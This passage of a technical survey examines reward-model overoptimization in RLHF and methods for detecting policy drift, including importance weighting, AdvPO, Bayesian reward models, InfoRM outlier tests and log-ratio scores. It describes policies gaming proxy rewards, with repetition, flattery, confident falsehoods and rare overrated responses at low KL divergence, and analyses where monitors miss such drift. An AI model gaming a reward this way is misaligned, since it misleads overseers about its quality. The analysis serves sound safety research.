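The first test of the idea used a toy problem with a single state. The action is a point in a square, the true reward has many separate peaks, and the reward model is a neural network with four hidden units. Because there is only one state, a score based only on the prompt cannot change. The ordinary policy's true reward rose, then fell as the policy moved into regions where the reward model was inaccurate. Retraining the reward model with importance weights made it more accurate around the current policy, and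 after three rounds the policy came close to the optimum. This is a clear case of overoptimization without any prompt shift, although the problem is far simpler than language.

A theorem in the paper bounds the reweighted model's excess error by an amount that grows with the largest weight, which can become enormous when a real language model is trained for a long time. If the current policy is e^100 times as likely as the reference policy to write a given pair, the pair's weight is about 10^43. The researchers therefore raise every weight to the power 0.001, which turns 10^43 into 1.11. A pair that has become e^100 times less likely gets a weight of 0.90. These weights differ so little that the retrained reward model is trained on almost the same mix of data as before, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to it.

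The method still beat ordinary PPO. On summarization of Reddit posts with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, PPO won 62.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries and the new method won 73.6%, averaged over three random seeds, with a larger "gold" reward model as judge. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeler and judge instead, PPO won 57.0% and the new method 70.4%. All these runs reuse the original comparisons and prompts.

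The method also resets part of the optimizer. Its KL penalty now measures divergence from the policy at the end of the previous stage instead of from the supervised model, so the policy can move further overall. A separate set of runs measures how much each change contributes.

| Run (Pythia-1B, one seed each) | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO, value function and optimizer reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
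| PPO, new KL reference, same reward model | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Changing only the KL reference and keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the full method gains. So that reward model could still guide the policy to better summaries after the policy moved farther than the original penalty had allowed. Much of PPO's shortfall here came from too little optimization rather than overoptimization.

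The other 4.2 points may come from the updated reward model. The evidence for this is weak because each run used one seed, and PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across seeds in the main comparison. None of the five runs retrains the reward model with equal weights, so they can't separate the effect of the weighting from the effect of training a new model. The best evidence that the reward model update contributes something is that loosening PPO's original KL penalty raised its gold score, but not to the level of the full method.

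#### Adapting to unlabeled responses

DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trains the reward model on the new responses without labels. It adds a second output, called a critic, which learns to tell the embeddings of the old, labeled data from those of the new data. The network then adjusts its embeddings so that the critic can no longer tell them apart, while the reward output keeps training on the labeled comparisons. This is meant to help preferences learned on the old responses carry over to the new ones.

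The supporting theorem shows that the reward model's error on the new data is at most its error on the old data plus K·W/2. W is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new data, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, and K limits how sharply the reward can change between nearby inputs. The distance covers prompts and responses together, so the same bound applies whether the prompts or the responses shift. With a fixed prompt pool, only changes in the responses contribute to W.

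To test this during RLHF, the researchers used a dataset of requests that sound harmful, some of which the model should comply with and some of which it should refuse. The true reward is whether the model chooses correctly. After each epoch of PPO, they sampled responses from the updated policy and adapted the reward model to them. Across three seeds, this policy improved faster than one trained against a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts.

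The test has an objective answer, which makes it reliable but narrow. Unlabeled responses don't indicate their own quality, and the researchers acknowledge that the network can align two sets of embeddings without transferring the intended concept. In their example, a model that learns to pick the vegetable from a group of fruits could align fruits with vegetables and keep the rule "not fruit", which gives the wrong answer when the task is reversed. The same could happen in RLHF. If the new responses are all longer, the network may learn to ignore length, which would help if the reward model overrated it. It may also match the long answers with whichever old answers they most resemble, regardless of quality.

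### Differences between prompts on a fixed pool

Both methods update the reward model for changed responses, and both improve the policy. Neither experiment has a matching condition with new prompts, so the results cannot show that responses are the larger problem. The prompt may also still matter on a fixed pool.

A reward model can be easier to exploit on some familiar prompts than on others. Singhal and colleagues found that length explained nearly all of the reward gain on WebGPT's questions but only about half on Stack's technical questions. In Anthropic's constitutional AI work, over-training produced stock reassurances mostly in replies to red-teaming prompts. The developers had included such prompts on purpose, so the prompts' novelty did not cause the reassurances.

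Suppose 10% of the prompts in a pool concern safety, and during training the gap between proxy and gold reward grows by 2 points on those prompts and by 0.1 on the rest. The average gap grows by 0.29. A prompt-only score that identifies safety prompts would show where the exploitation is concentrated, but it could not show when the exploitation began, because its value is the same before and after training. The prompt affects how large the error can be, but whether the error occurs depends on the policy's responses.

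The same pattern holds when a model is the judge. In the 2026 Spider run described earlier, the judge failed to penalize a new answer format on familiar questions, and this failure depended on the change in responses. Changed responses do not always cause a failure, however, since longer answers in the calibrated-reward experiment did not widen the gap between reward and accuracy.

The number of prompts in the preference data may also matter. Aouad and colleagues varied it from 2 to the full 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on the new test prompts.

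That peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance for the smallest proxy, although log M without the root explained 99.0%. The growth is slow, since a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

The researchers interpret M as the amount of preference data, but the number of prompts grows in proportion to M. The improvement on new prompts could therefore come from more kinds of prompt, more comparisons, or both. Spreading a fixed 300,000 comparisons over 100, 1,000 or 10,000 prompts would separate the two effects.

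Their theory leaves room for an effect of prompts. It includes a number p, the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and limits the gain in gold reward to

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and K is now the KL divergence allowed to the policy. The researchers describe p as a simple stand-in for how well preference data generalize from one prompt to another. With 300,000 comparisons and a large K, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the limit from 4.7σ to 3.6σ. So in this model, preference data support less optimization when their prompts have less in common with the prompts being optimized. The result is an upper bound in a simplified model, and the researchers do not treat p as central.

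Experiments show that reward models are less accurate on the kinds of responses that become common during training, and that this can happen on a single unchanging input. This evidence does not establish that reward models fail on new responses but not on new prompts. When the prompt pool is fixed, any exploitation must occur in the responses. Only LeVine and colleagues compare the two kinds of shift on equal terms, and they use translated and scrambled text.

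To settle the comparison for actual RLHF, researchers would need to train a reward model on one set of prompts, then optimize two policies against it until both reach the same KL divergence. One policy would train on similar prompts and the other on unfamiliar ones. If the proxy–gold gap grew by 1 point in both runs, unfamiliar prompts would not make drift more harmful. If it grew by 1 point on similar prompts and 3 on unfamiliar ones, a prompt-only score taken before training could help forecast which prompts will be exploited most.

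## Scores on the prompt and response together

A joint score can detect a change in the policy's responses that a prompt-only score misses, because the response is part of its input. The developer encodes the prompt and response as one text, keeps a single vector, usually the hidden state at the last token, and measures its distance from a pooled reference set. That set mixes examples from many prompts, and the score uses the same mean and covariance for every new example, so variation between prompts can hide a change in the responses.

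The plain 80-word answer to the sleep question and the 250-word answer with headings now get different vectors and usually different scores. The reference set determines what the difference means. If the set is the reward model's training data, the score measures how well that data covers a response. If the set contains responses from the reference policy, the score measures policy drift. The two sets overlap in the basic recipe, but they differ when labelers compare responses from several models, as InstructGPT's labelers did.

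### Uncertainty from the last layer

An early use of this idea in RLHF is AdvPO, the 2024 method in which Zhang and colleagues train a policy against the worst reward function in a confidence region. To build that region they need a measure of the reward model's uncertainty, and they compute it from the embedding φ(x,y) that feeds the last layer:

U(x,y) = b · √( φᵀ M⁻¹ φ ), where M = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over all chosen and rejected responses

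Here b sets the size of the confidence region, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive constant that makes M invertible. Suppose λ is 1 and the preference data contain 5,000 pairs, which give 10,000 embeddings. The average squared component of those embeddings is 1 along one direction and 0 along another. A new embedding of length 1 gets an uncertainty of 0.01b if it points in the first direction and b if it points in the second. The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but it does not subtract the mean, and M grows with the number of examples.

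A theorem supports the formula by showing that, with high probability, the true reward differs from the predicted one by at most U plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, but real reward models have finite width, so the evidence for U is mainly experimental.

The main test of U used a 13-billion-parameter gold model to label the data, and a proxy and policy with 7 billion parameters each. The researchers saved responses every 10 steps of PPO, on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. U rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, whose combined size was chosen to match the proxy's, tracked the gap less well. On the summaries, the ensemble's disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three did not help.

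Training time may explain part of the correlation between U and the gap. Both rise as PPO proceeds, and anything else that grows with drift, such as response length, could also correlate with the gap across a whole run. A stricter test would check whether, among responses from the same training step, those with higher U have larger errors.

U can also be low where the reward model is wrong. The reward model learns from the difference between two responses to one prompt, but M adds up whole embeddings. Suppose the two responses in every training pair have the same length, while lengths range from 50 to 500 tokens across prompts. The embeddings then vary widely along the length direction, so U is low for long answers. But the training pairs don't show whether people prefer longer answers, so the reward model's weight on length could be badly wrong.

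AdvPO does not simply subtract U from each reward. Its worst-case problem has an exact solution, in which the penalty on a response is

(1/c) · φ(x,y)ᵀ M⁻¹ g, with c = √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g ) / b

The vector g is the mean embedding of the policy's responses minus the mean embedding of a set of reference responses. The average penalty on the policy's responses minus the average penalty on the reference responses is b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g), so AdvPO penalizes the distance between the two mean embeddings. If half the responses move one way along some axis and half move equally far the other way, g stays at zero along that axis and AdvPO applies no penalty for the shift, whereas a per-response penalty would lower the reward of both halves. This is consistent with the paper's lemma that AdvPO uses uncertainty less conservatively than per-response penalties do.

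The researchers then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies in pairs. GPT-4 and human labelers judged the answers together, because GPT-4 alone showed a strong position bias. The remaining results in each comparison are ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty with U, against PPO | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |
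| AdvPO, against PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| AdvPO, against PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| AdvPO, against the per-response penalty with U | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| AdvPO, against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

AdvPO beats PPO by 57 points on summaries, but by only 16 when PPO also subtracts the reward of the reference responses. Much of the gain on summaries seems to come from the reference responses, as with the contrastive rewards of Shen and colleagues, and less from the uncertainty. On dialogue, AdvPO leads by about 11 points whether or not PPO subtracts that reward.

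### Uncertainty from the comparisons

A Bayesian reward model avoids U's blind spot by asking how firmly the comparisons fix the model's weights. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, build one with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each large weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product of two narrow matrices. They first train the reward model in the ordinary way. Then they apply the Laplace approximation, which treats the LoRA weights as normally distributed around their trained values with covariance

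Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹

H is the curvature of the training loss at the trained weights, and λ comes from a prior that favours small weights. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data have fixed that weight and its variance is small. If the loss stays flat, the weight could take many values. The variance of a reward is then

variance of r(x,y) = ∇rᵀ Σ ∇r

where ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to the LoRA weights. With λ = 1, a direction with curvature 99 contributes a variance of 0.01, and a direction that the data never tested keeps the prior's variance of 1.

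H is approximately the matrix from the logistic regression behind novelty scores, with gradients in place of embeddings, so it depends on how the two responses in each training pair differ. In the example, both responses in each pair have the same length, so the pairs add almost no curvature along the length direction. A long answer therefore correctly keeps a high variance.

The variance grows away from the training data only when the new response's reward depends on weights that the comparisons constrained poorly, so text that looks bizarre to a reader can still get a low variance. Yang and colleagues give an example of bizarre text from a policy after long reinforcement learning. Asked to name a company that gives back to its community, the policy repeated phrases about ensuring compliance and quality. The proxy scored the passage 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

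The researchers penalize uncertainty by subtracting a multiple of either the variance or the standard deviation from the reward. The choice can matter because Bradley–Terry training never fixes the reward offset that all responses to a prompt share. Suppose uncertainty about this offset contributes a variance of 9 to each of two responses, and one response has an additional independent variance of 1. With a multiplier of 1, the variance penalties are 9 and 10, so the shared part cancels and the penalties differ by 1. The standard deviation penalties are 3 and 3.16, so they differ by only 0.16. In the experiments, the two penalties performed about equally, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance.

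Those experiments used best-of-n sampling. The proxy had 70 million parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Choosing responses by the proxy reward alone eventually lowered the gold reward. Subtracting the uncertainty from that reward helped considerably, and the penalties grew with n, which suggests that high-scoring candidates had uncertain rewards.

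Best-of-n is a mild test, however. At n = 12,500 the usual formula gives a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, which Yang and colleagues note is an upper bound. Every candidate is also sampled from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning can produce responses that the reference policy would almost never generate, and the best-of-n results don't show whether the variance keeps rising for such responses.

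### An information bottleneck and an outlier test

AdvPO and the Bayesian method use a reward model trained in the usual way. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward model so that a response lands far from the reference set mainly when it differs in ways that matter for preference. The model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt-response pair into a latent representation of 128 or 256 numbers before computing the reward. For each number, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution and draws a random value from it. A small network then computes the reward from these values.

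Training charges a price for information. To the usual preference loss it adds a coefficient times the KL divergence between each number's distribution and a standard normal. A number that always has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 carries nothing about the text and costs nothing. If one has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for some response, it costs

½ · (1² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²) ≈ 0.82 nats

With a coefficient of 0.1, the setting that worked best on Llama2-7B, that adds 0.08 to the loss for each response. This penalty is substantial, since a reward model that guesses has a loss of 0.69 per pair. Keeping a feature lowers the total loss only if it improves the model's predictions enough to offset the penalty. Length predicts human choices a little, so the penalty may not remove it entirely. Policies trained against InfoRM wrote shorter answers than policies trained against a standard reward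 model.

To measure drift, Miao and colleagues run the supervised model's responses through InfoRM and compute the mean and covariance of their latent representations. They then use these to calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance of each of the trained policy's responses from the supervised mean. If the supervised responses are normally distributed in d dimensions, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The test flags a response if a squared distance at least as large would occur less than 1% of the time under that distribution. In 128 dimensions, the cut-off is about 168. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of responses flagged.

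The researchers tested this on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled the policy's responses as hacked or normal. In plots of the latent space, the hacked responses lie far from the supervised model's responses, while the normal ones stay close. The share of flagged responses stayed low when InfoRM was the reward model, but with a standard reward model it was low early on and then rose sharply.

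The IBL penalty also uses the distance in training, subtracting γ times the Mahalanobis distance from the reward, with a recommended γ of 0.1. Policies trained with this penalty get a low flagged share almost by construction, because the penalty targets the quantity the test measures. GPT-4's comparisons of the answers are better evidence. On Llama2-7B, adding the penalty to InfoRM won 39.2% of comparisons and lost 16.3% on harmlessness prompts, but won only 28.2% and lost 24.2% on helpfulness prompts.

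The pattern reversed against InfoRM with a KL penalty. The latent penalty won 57.0% of comparisons and lost 13.0% on helpfulness prompts, and won 30.0% and lost 24.2% on harmlessness prompts. Miao and colleagues explain that a KL penalty applies to any change in token probabilities, even a harmless rewording, while the latent penalty does not apply to rewording that the bottleneck discards.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained policies against a standard reward model instead of InfoRM and used the flagged share to decide when to stop. On both datasets tested, these policies did better than policies trained with a KL penalty. The result isn't circular because InfoRM was only a monitor, but developers have to train a second reward model to use this method.

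A proof connects the latent penalty to worst-case optimization over a confidence region like AdvPO's. The proof assumes that the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the supervised model. But responses to the same prompt share its subject and often its format, so they are not independent, and the penalty has the same blind spot as U.

### One response or a thousand

The sharp rise in the flagged share may come from the arithmetic of the chi-squared test rather than from a sudden start to hacking. Suppose the supervised responses are exactly normal in a latent space of 128 dimensions, and training moves every response by s standard deviations along one axis. The mean squared distance then rises from 128 to 128 + s².

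| Shift along one axis (standard deviations) | Mean squared distance | Share flagged at 1% | AUROC of the squared distance | AUROC of that axis alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 132 | 2% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 144 | 9% | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 164 | 40% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 192 | 86% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With a steady drift of two standard deviations per stage, the share of responses flagged therefore barely changes at first and then jumps. The jump happens when many responses cross the cut-off, which can be long after the drift began.

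At a shift of 2, the informative axis alone does as well as response length did in the earlier example. The squared distance has an AUROC of only 0.57 because it adds that axis to 127 others that contribute only noise. Its standard deviation across responses is about 16, so an increase of 4 is very hard to detect in a single response.

Averaging over many responses makes the drift detectable. The mean squared distance of 1,000 independent responses has a standard error of about 0.5, so the same increase of 4 is about 8 standard errors. A developer can be almost certain that the policy has changed even if they cannot identify a response that shows it. At the 1% cut-off, the test flags about 20 of the 1,000 responses, and it would have flagged about 10 without any drift.

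Comparing the batch's mean embedding with the reference mean, as AdvPO's g does, is even more sensitive. If the reference mean is exact, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means, multiplied by 1,000, averages 128 without drift, again with a spread of 16. A shift of 2 standard deviations adds 4,000, and even a shift of 0.2 adds 40. However, opposite shifts cancel in the mean. If half the responses shift by 2 in one direction and half by 2 in the other, the batch mean doesn't change, but the average squared distance of individual embeddings from the reference mean still rises by 4.

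The flagged share alone cannot distinguish widespread drift from larger drift in a minority of responses. If every response shifts by 4 standard deviations, the test flags about 9%. If 10% of responses shift by 8 standard deviations and the rest don't move, it also flags about 9%. The mean squared distance is 144 in the first case and 134 in the second, so reporting it with the flagged share helps distinguish them.

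These calculations treat the reference mean and covariance as exact, but a developer has to estimate them, and the error is large when there are many dimensions. With 1,000 reference responses, new responses from an unchanged policy have a mean squared distance of about 147 instead of 128, and the test flags about one in seven of them. Before the test, Miao and colleagues also apply a mapping that makes hacked responses easier to distinguish, and they keep only samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid so that the distribution looks more normal. Either step can move the real false-alarm rate away from 1%.

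The remedy is to hold back some responses from the supervised model, pass them through the same steps and use their scores as the baseline. With 1,000 held-back responses and 1,000 new ones, the shift of 2 standard deviations still produces a difference of about five standard errors. Both batches should come from the same mix of prompts, because a change in the mix could also produce a difference.

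A batch can thus reveal drifts too small to detect in any single response, but its average doesn't show whether the change is good. A single response is informative only when its score is extreme, and even then someone has to read it, or have a gold model score it, to find out why.

### What GPT-4's hacking labels cover

Miao and colleagues' evidence that outliers are hacked responses depends on how GPT-4 labels hacking. Their instructions list three signs: severe repetition, refusing an ordinary request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. GPT-4 receives a prompt and one response, but not the reward, and answers yes, no or invalid. Its label therefore reflects bad style or relevance, not whether the reward model overrated the response.

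In one of their examples, a policy asked about weird Christmas traditions describes a few and then repeatedly wishes the reader a joyful holiday. In another, a policy asked which soil suits a cactus gives a sound answer and then drifts into instructions for moving a succulent outdoors. Both answers are long and full of stock phrases, so a detector that measured only length and repetition might also flag them. Comparing how well latent distance and response length predict the same labels would show how much the bottleneck adds.

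The criteria also omit failures that reward models are known to score highly. A short, fluent answer that confidently states something false matches none of the three signs, and neither does one that flatters the user. If such answers lie close to the supervised model's responses in the latent space, GPT-4 would label them normal, and the detector would seem correct in not flagging them.

Miao and colleagues find harmlessness prompts more prone to hacking than helpfulness prompts. With InfoRM, late training no longer lowered the win rate on helpfulness prompts, but it still lowered it somewhat on harmlessness prompts. Their main runs use equal numbers of each kind. A run with two helpfulness prompts for each harmlessness prompt would produce fewer hacked responses even if the policy behaved identically on each prompt, so the share of responses flagged across the whole pool depends on the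 mix of prompts.

### Which distance and which embedding

The choice of distance measure matters as well as the choice of latent space. Miao and colleagues compared three distances in InfoRM's latent space, using Llama2-7B and general-instruction prompts from AlpacaFarm. Only the Mahalanobis distance separated hacked responses from the rest. Euclidean distances for the two groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distances clustered near zero for every kind of response.

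Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for covariance, can detect a shift that Euclidean distance misses. Suppose responses vary with a standard deviation of 1 in 127 directions and 0.1 in one other, and reward hacking moves a response by 1 along that narrow direction. The average squared Euclidean distance rises from about 127 to 128, a small change compared with its standard deviation of about 16. The average squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 128 to 228. Mahalanobis distance can also raise false alarms, because a trivial change along a narrow direction also produces a large distance.

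In a standard reward model's latent space, outliers were scattered and did not reliably coincide with hacked responses. Miao and colleagues conclude that their penalty and the share of responses they flag apply only in InfoRM's latent space. This conclusion is in some tension with AdvPO's results. AdvPO computes uncertainty from the last layer of an ordinary reward model, and that uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward.

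Both findings may be correct, because the studies tested different things. Miao and colleagues used plots to judge whether individual outliers matched GPT-4's labels, with the supervised model's responses as the reference. Zhang and colleagues measured coverage by the preference data and compared it with the gold reward over a whole run. An ordinary embedding could be too noisy to pick out single bad responses and still show that a policy has drifted. Testing both scores on the same responses, with a gold model used to determine the errors, would show whether this explains the conflict.

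### Adding the policy's hidden states

A reward model's encoder reads only the finished text, so it has no information about how the policy produced it. R2M, a 2026 method by Huang and colleagues, adds that information by feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward model. An attention layer combines the reward model's embedding of the prompt and response with the policy's last-layer hidden states for the same text. The reward comes from a weighted mix of the original and combined embeddings. The weight on the original starts at 1 and falls during training to a set minimum.

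After each policy update, R2M retrains only the attention layer and the final scoring layer, using no new labels. For each prompt, it treats the response with the highest reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to that pair. An additional term widens the gaps between rewards for responses to the same prompt, because these scores tend to bunch together late in training.

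With Llama3-8B as the policy, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of chat questions, was 30.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 38.2% with R2M. Retraining the scoring layer alone gave 31.8%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 26.4%, so the policy's states seem to carry useful information. R2M's answers were about 8% shorter than those from ordinary reinforcement learning.

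It is less clear whether R2M makes the reward model harder to exploit. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, but those pairs come from a fixed dataset, not from the drifted policy. The policy moved further from its starting point and earned higher rewards, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign that it could update aggressively without overoptimizing. Rising rewards are weak evidence for that when the reward model is also changing. The win rates are better evidence, though they measure the finished policy, not the reward model's errors.

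Labeling pairs with the reward model's own scores could also entrench a bias. If the model overrates long answers, the longest answer in a group will often get the highest score and be labeled as preferred, and training on that label will reinforce the preference for length. The shorter answers suggest that this effect did not dominate here, but the design has no check on it that is independent of the reward model. R2M outputs a reward but no measure of unfamiliarity, so developers who use it would still need a separate score to detect drift.

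## Scores on the response given the prompt

A joint score compares each response with responses to many other prompts, so differences between prompts add noise. A prompt-conditional score removes this noise by measuring how unusual a response is for its own prompt.

Suppose one direction in the embedding tracks formality. Average formality varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 3, because legal questions draw more formal answers than requests for jokes. Responses to a single prompt vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. Training shifts every response by 2. A linear score that pools all prompts has a standard deviation of √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, so the difference between a random new response and a random old one has a standard deviation of 4.47, and the AUROC is Φ(2/4.47) = 0.67. If the developer first subtracts each prompt's average, the standard deviation of the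 score falls to 1 and the AUROC rises to Φ(2/1.41) = 0.92.

The gain depends on how much the prompts' averages vary in the direction of the drift. If their standard deviation were only 0.5, the pooled score would already reach 0.90.

### Distance from reference responses to the same prompt

Developers don't know each prompt's true average, but they can estimate it by sampling several responses from the reference policy and averaging their embeddings. In the example, the AUROC is 0.84 when centering on one reference response, 0.90 with four, and 0.91 with eight, so a few samples per prompt capture most of the benefit.

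To turn the centered embedding into a Mahalanobis distance, developers also need the covariance of responses to the same prompt. Eight responses are too few to estimate a 128-dimensional covariance matrix, so developers can subtract each prompt's mean and estimate one matrix from the residuals of all prompts. In the formality example, a shift of 2 adds 4 to the squared distance with this matrix, but only 0.4 with the covariance of all responses computed without subtracting the prompt means. The standard error calculated earlier for 1,000 responses is about 0.5, so developers could detect an increase of 4 in a batch of that size, but not an increase of 0.4.

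Sharing one matrix assumes that responses vary equally for every prompt. But answers to "What is the capital of France?" are nearly identical, while stories about a dragon differ widely. The shared matrix therefore gives novelty scores that are too low for odd answers to the capital question and too high for ordinary dragon stories.

If the reference policy refuses a borderline request half the time, its responses form two clusters, and the distance to the nearest reference response again works better than the distance to the mean. But if the policy stops refusing altogether, every new response still lies close to an old one, so neither distance detects the change.

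### The log-ratio and KL divergence

Developers who can compute response probabilities don't need an embedding. They can score each response by how much more likely it has become:

ℓ(x,y) = log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x)

The average of ℓ over the current policy's responses is the KL divergence. PPO trainers that penalize divergence already compute ℓ, so using it as a score takes almost no extra computation.

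When both policies answer the same prompts, no score separates their responses better than the ratio of the probabilities the two policies assign to each response. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio gives the most powerful test between the two policies. For example, suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and training concentrates the policy on two of them.

| Response | Probability under π0 | Probability after training | −log π0 | Log-ratio |
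|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.20 | −1.10 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1.61 | −∞ |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 | −∞ |

The KL divergence is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.62 nats, and the log-ratio separates new responses from old ones with an AUROC of 0.77.

The KL divergence is 0.62 nats whether A is the best of the four responses or the worst. KL measures every change, including improvement, so a high value does not show that the reward model has failed.

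The total log-ratio also grows with length. If each token has become 0.01 nats more likely on average, a 100-token response scores 1 and a 400-token response scores 4. Dividing by length removes the effect of length, but it also dilutes a single large change in a long answer, such as a new opening sentence.

#### High reward at low divergence

A low KL divergence doesn't rule out exploitation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. It proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the reference policy.

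A policy can gain a lot of proxy reward with little KL divergence from the reference policy by occasionally writing an extremely overrated response. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain response with probability e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion, and the proxy overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy gains 100 points of average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.14 nats.

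In this example, the overrated response has a log-ratio of 15.4, which stands out among the individual values but not in the average. Developers should therefore track the highest log-ratios as well as the average. They also need to sample enough responses, because a batch of 100 would contain no overrated response 37% of the time.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. The 7-billion-parameter Starling model's rewards for 16,000 texts from Llama-7B-chat were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. With light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. The researchers then searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. Writing the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They tested only two reward models and warn that future ones may have heavier tails.

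### Likelihood under the reference policy alone

Developers can use low likelihood under π0 as a novelty score without the current policy's probabilities, but this score can fall as the policy drifts. In the four-response example, the average reference log-likelihood rises from −1.28 before training to −0.95 after it, so the new responses are more probable under the reference policy than its own typical responses. As a drift detector, the score has an AUROC of 0.23, well below chance.

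This kind of concentration is common in reinforcement learning. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the optimal policy when people disagree about two responses. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by p^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer that response. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response and the reference policy writes both equally often. The optimal policy then writes the first 69% of the time at β = 0.5 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. A likelihood score cannot detect that the second has nearly disappeared, because both responses are familiar.

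*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) used each model to measure the perplexity of its own answers to prompts that provoke toxic answers. Perplexity rises as text becomes less probable. It fell during supervised fine-tuning and fell further during PPO or DPO, so the policies became more predictable, but this does not show that their answers became more likely under the original model. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes a rapid drop in the entropy of the policy's token choices when a program checks the answers, so policies also become more predictable without a learned reward model.

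Drift doesn't always raise the likelihood of responses under the original model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) compares ordinary KL-regularized RLHF, where a coefficient α equals 1, with variants that use other values of α. Lowering α moved the policies further from their starting models and increased perplexity. A score that flags low-likelihood responses could detect this kind of drift, toward text that is improbable under the original model.

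#### Typical sets

The same problem has come up with image models. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) discusses a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gives a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training data, even though its samples never look like house numbers.

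They suspect the explanation is the difference between probable individual outcomes and typical ones. In a standard normal distribution with 128 dimensions, the density is highest at the mean, but almost every sample lies about √128 ≈ 11.3 away from it. Samples almost always land in the typical set, which contains outcomes whose log-probability is close to average.

Suppose the reference policy chooses between two tokens at every position, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A typical 100-token response contains about 20 of the less likely tokens. The most probable response contains none, and the reference policy writes it only about twice in ten billion attempts. A policy that always picks the likelier token therefore writes text that the reference policy almost never would, but a novelty score based on low likelihood rates that text as the least novel possible.

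Nalisnick and colleagues replace the one-sided score with a two-sided test. They average −log p over a batch and measure how far the average is from the model's entropy, the expected value of −log p. They estimate the entropy from the training data and set the threshold by resampling held-out examples. A batch fails the test if it is either too probable or too improbable. In the four-response example, −log π0 has a standard deviation of 0.43 under the reference policy, so the average over 100 responses has a standard error of 0.04. The drift lowers the average by 0.33, about eight standard errors.

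The test detected several of the shifts that the plain likelihood had missed, but its results on the same pair of datasets varied sharply between models. It can also fail when the new typical set lies inside the old one. Suppose training moves the four probabilities to 0.74, 0, 0 and 0.26. The average of −log π0 stays at 1.28, so the test misses the change, although the KL divergence is 0.70 nats. Comparing the whole distribution of log-likelihoods would detect it, because responses with intermediate values no longer occur.

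Some prompts allow many more good answers than others, so developers need a baseline that suits the prompt when they score a single response. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that when a language model writes a long text, the average of −log₂ p per token converges to the average entropy of the token distributions along that text. Developers can use this average entropy as the baseline and compute it from the same pass through the model as the probabilities, without reference responses.

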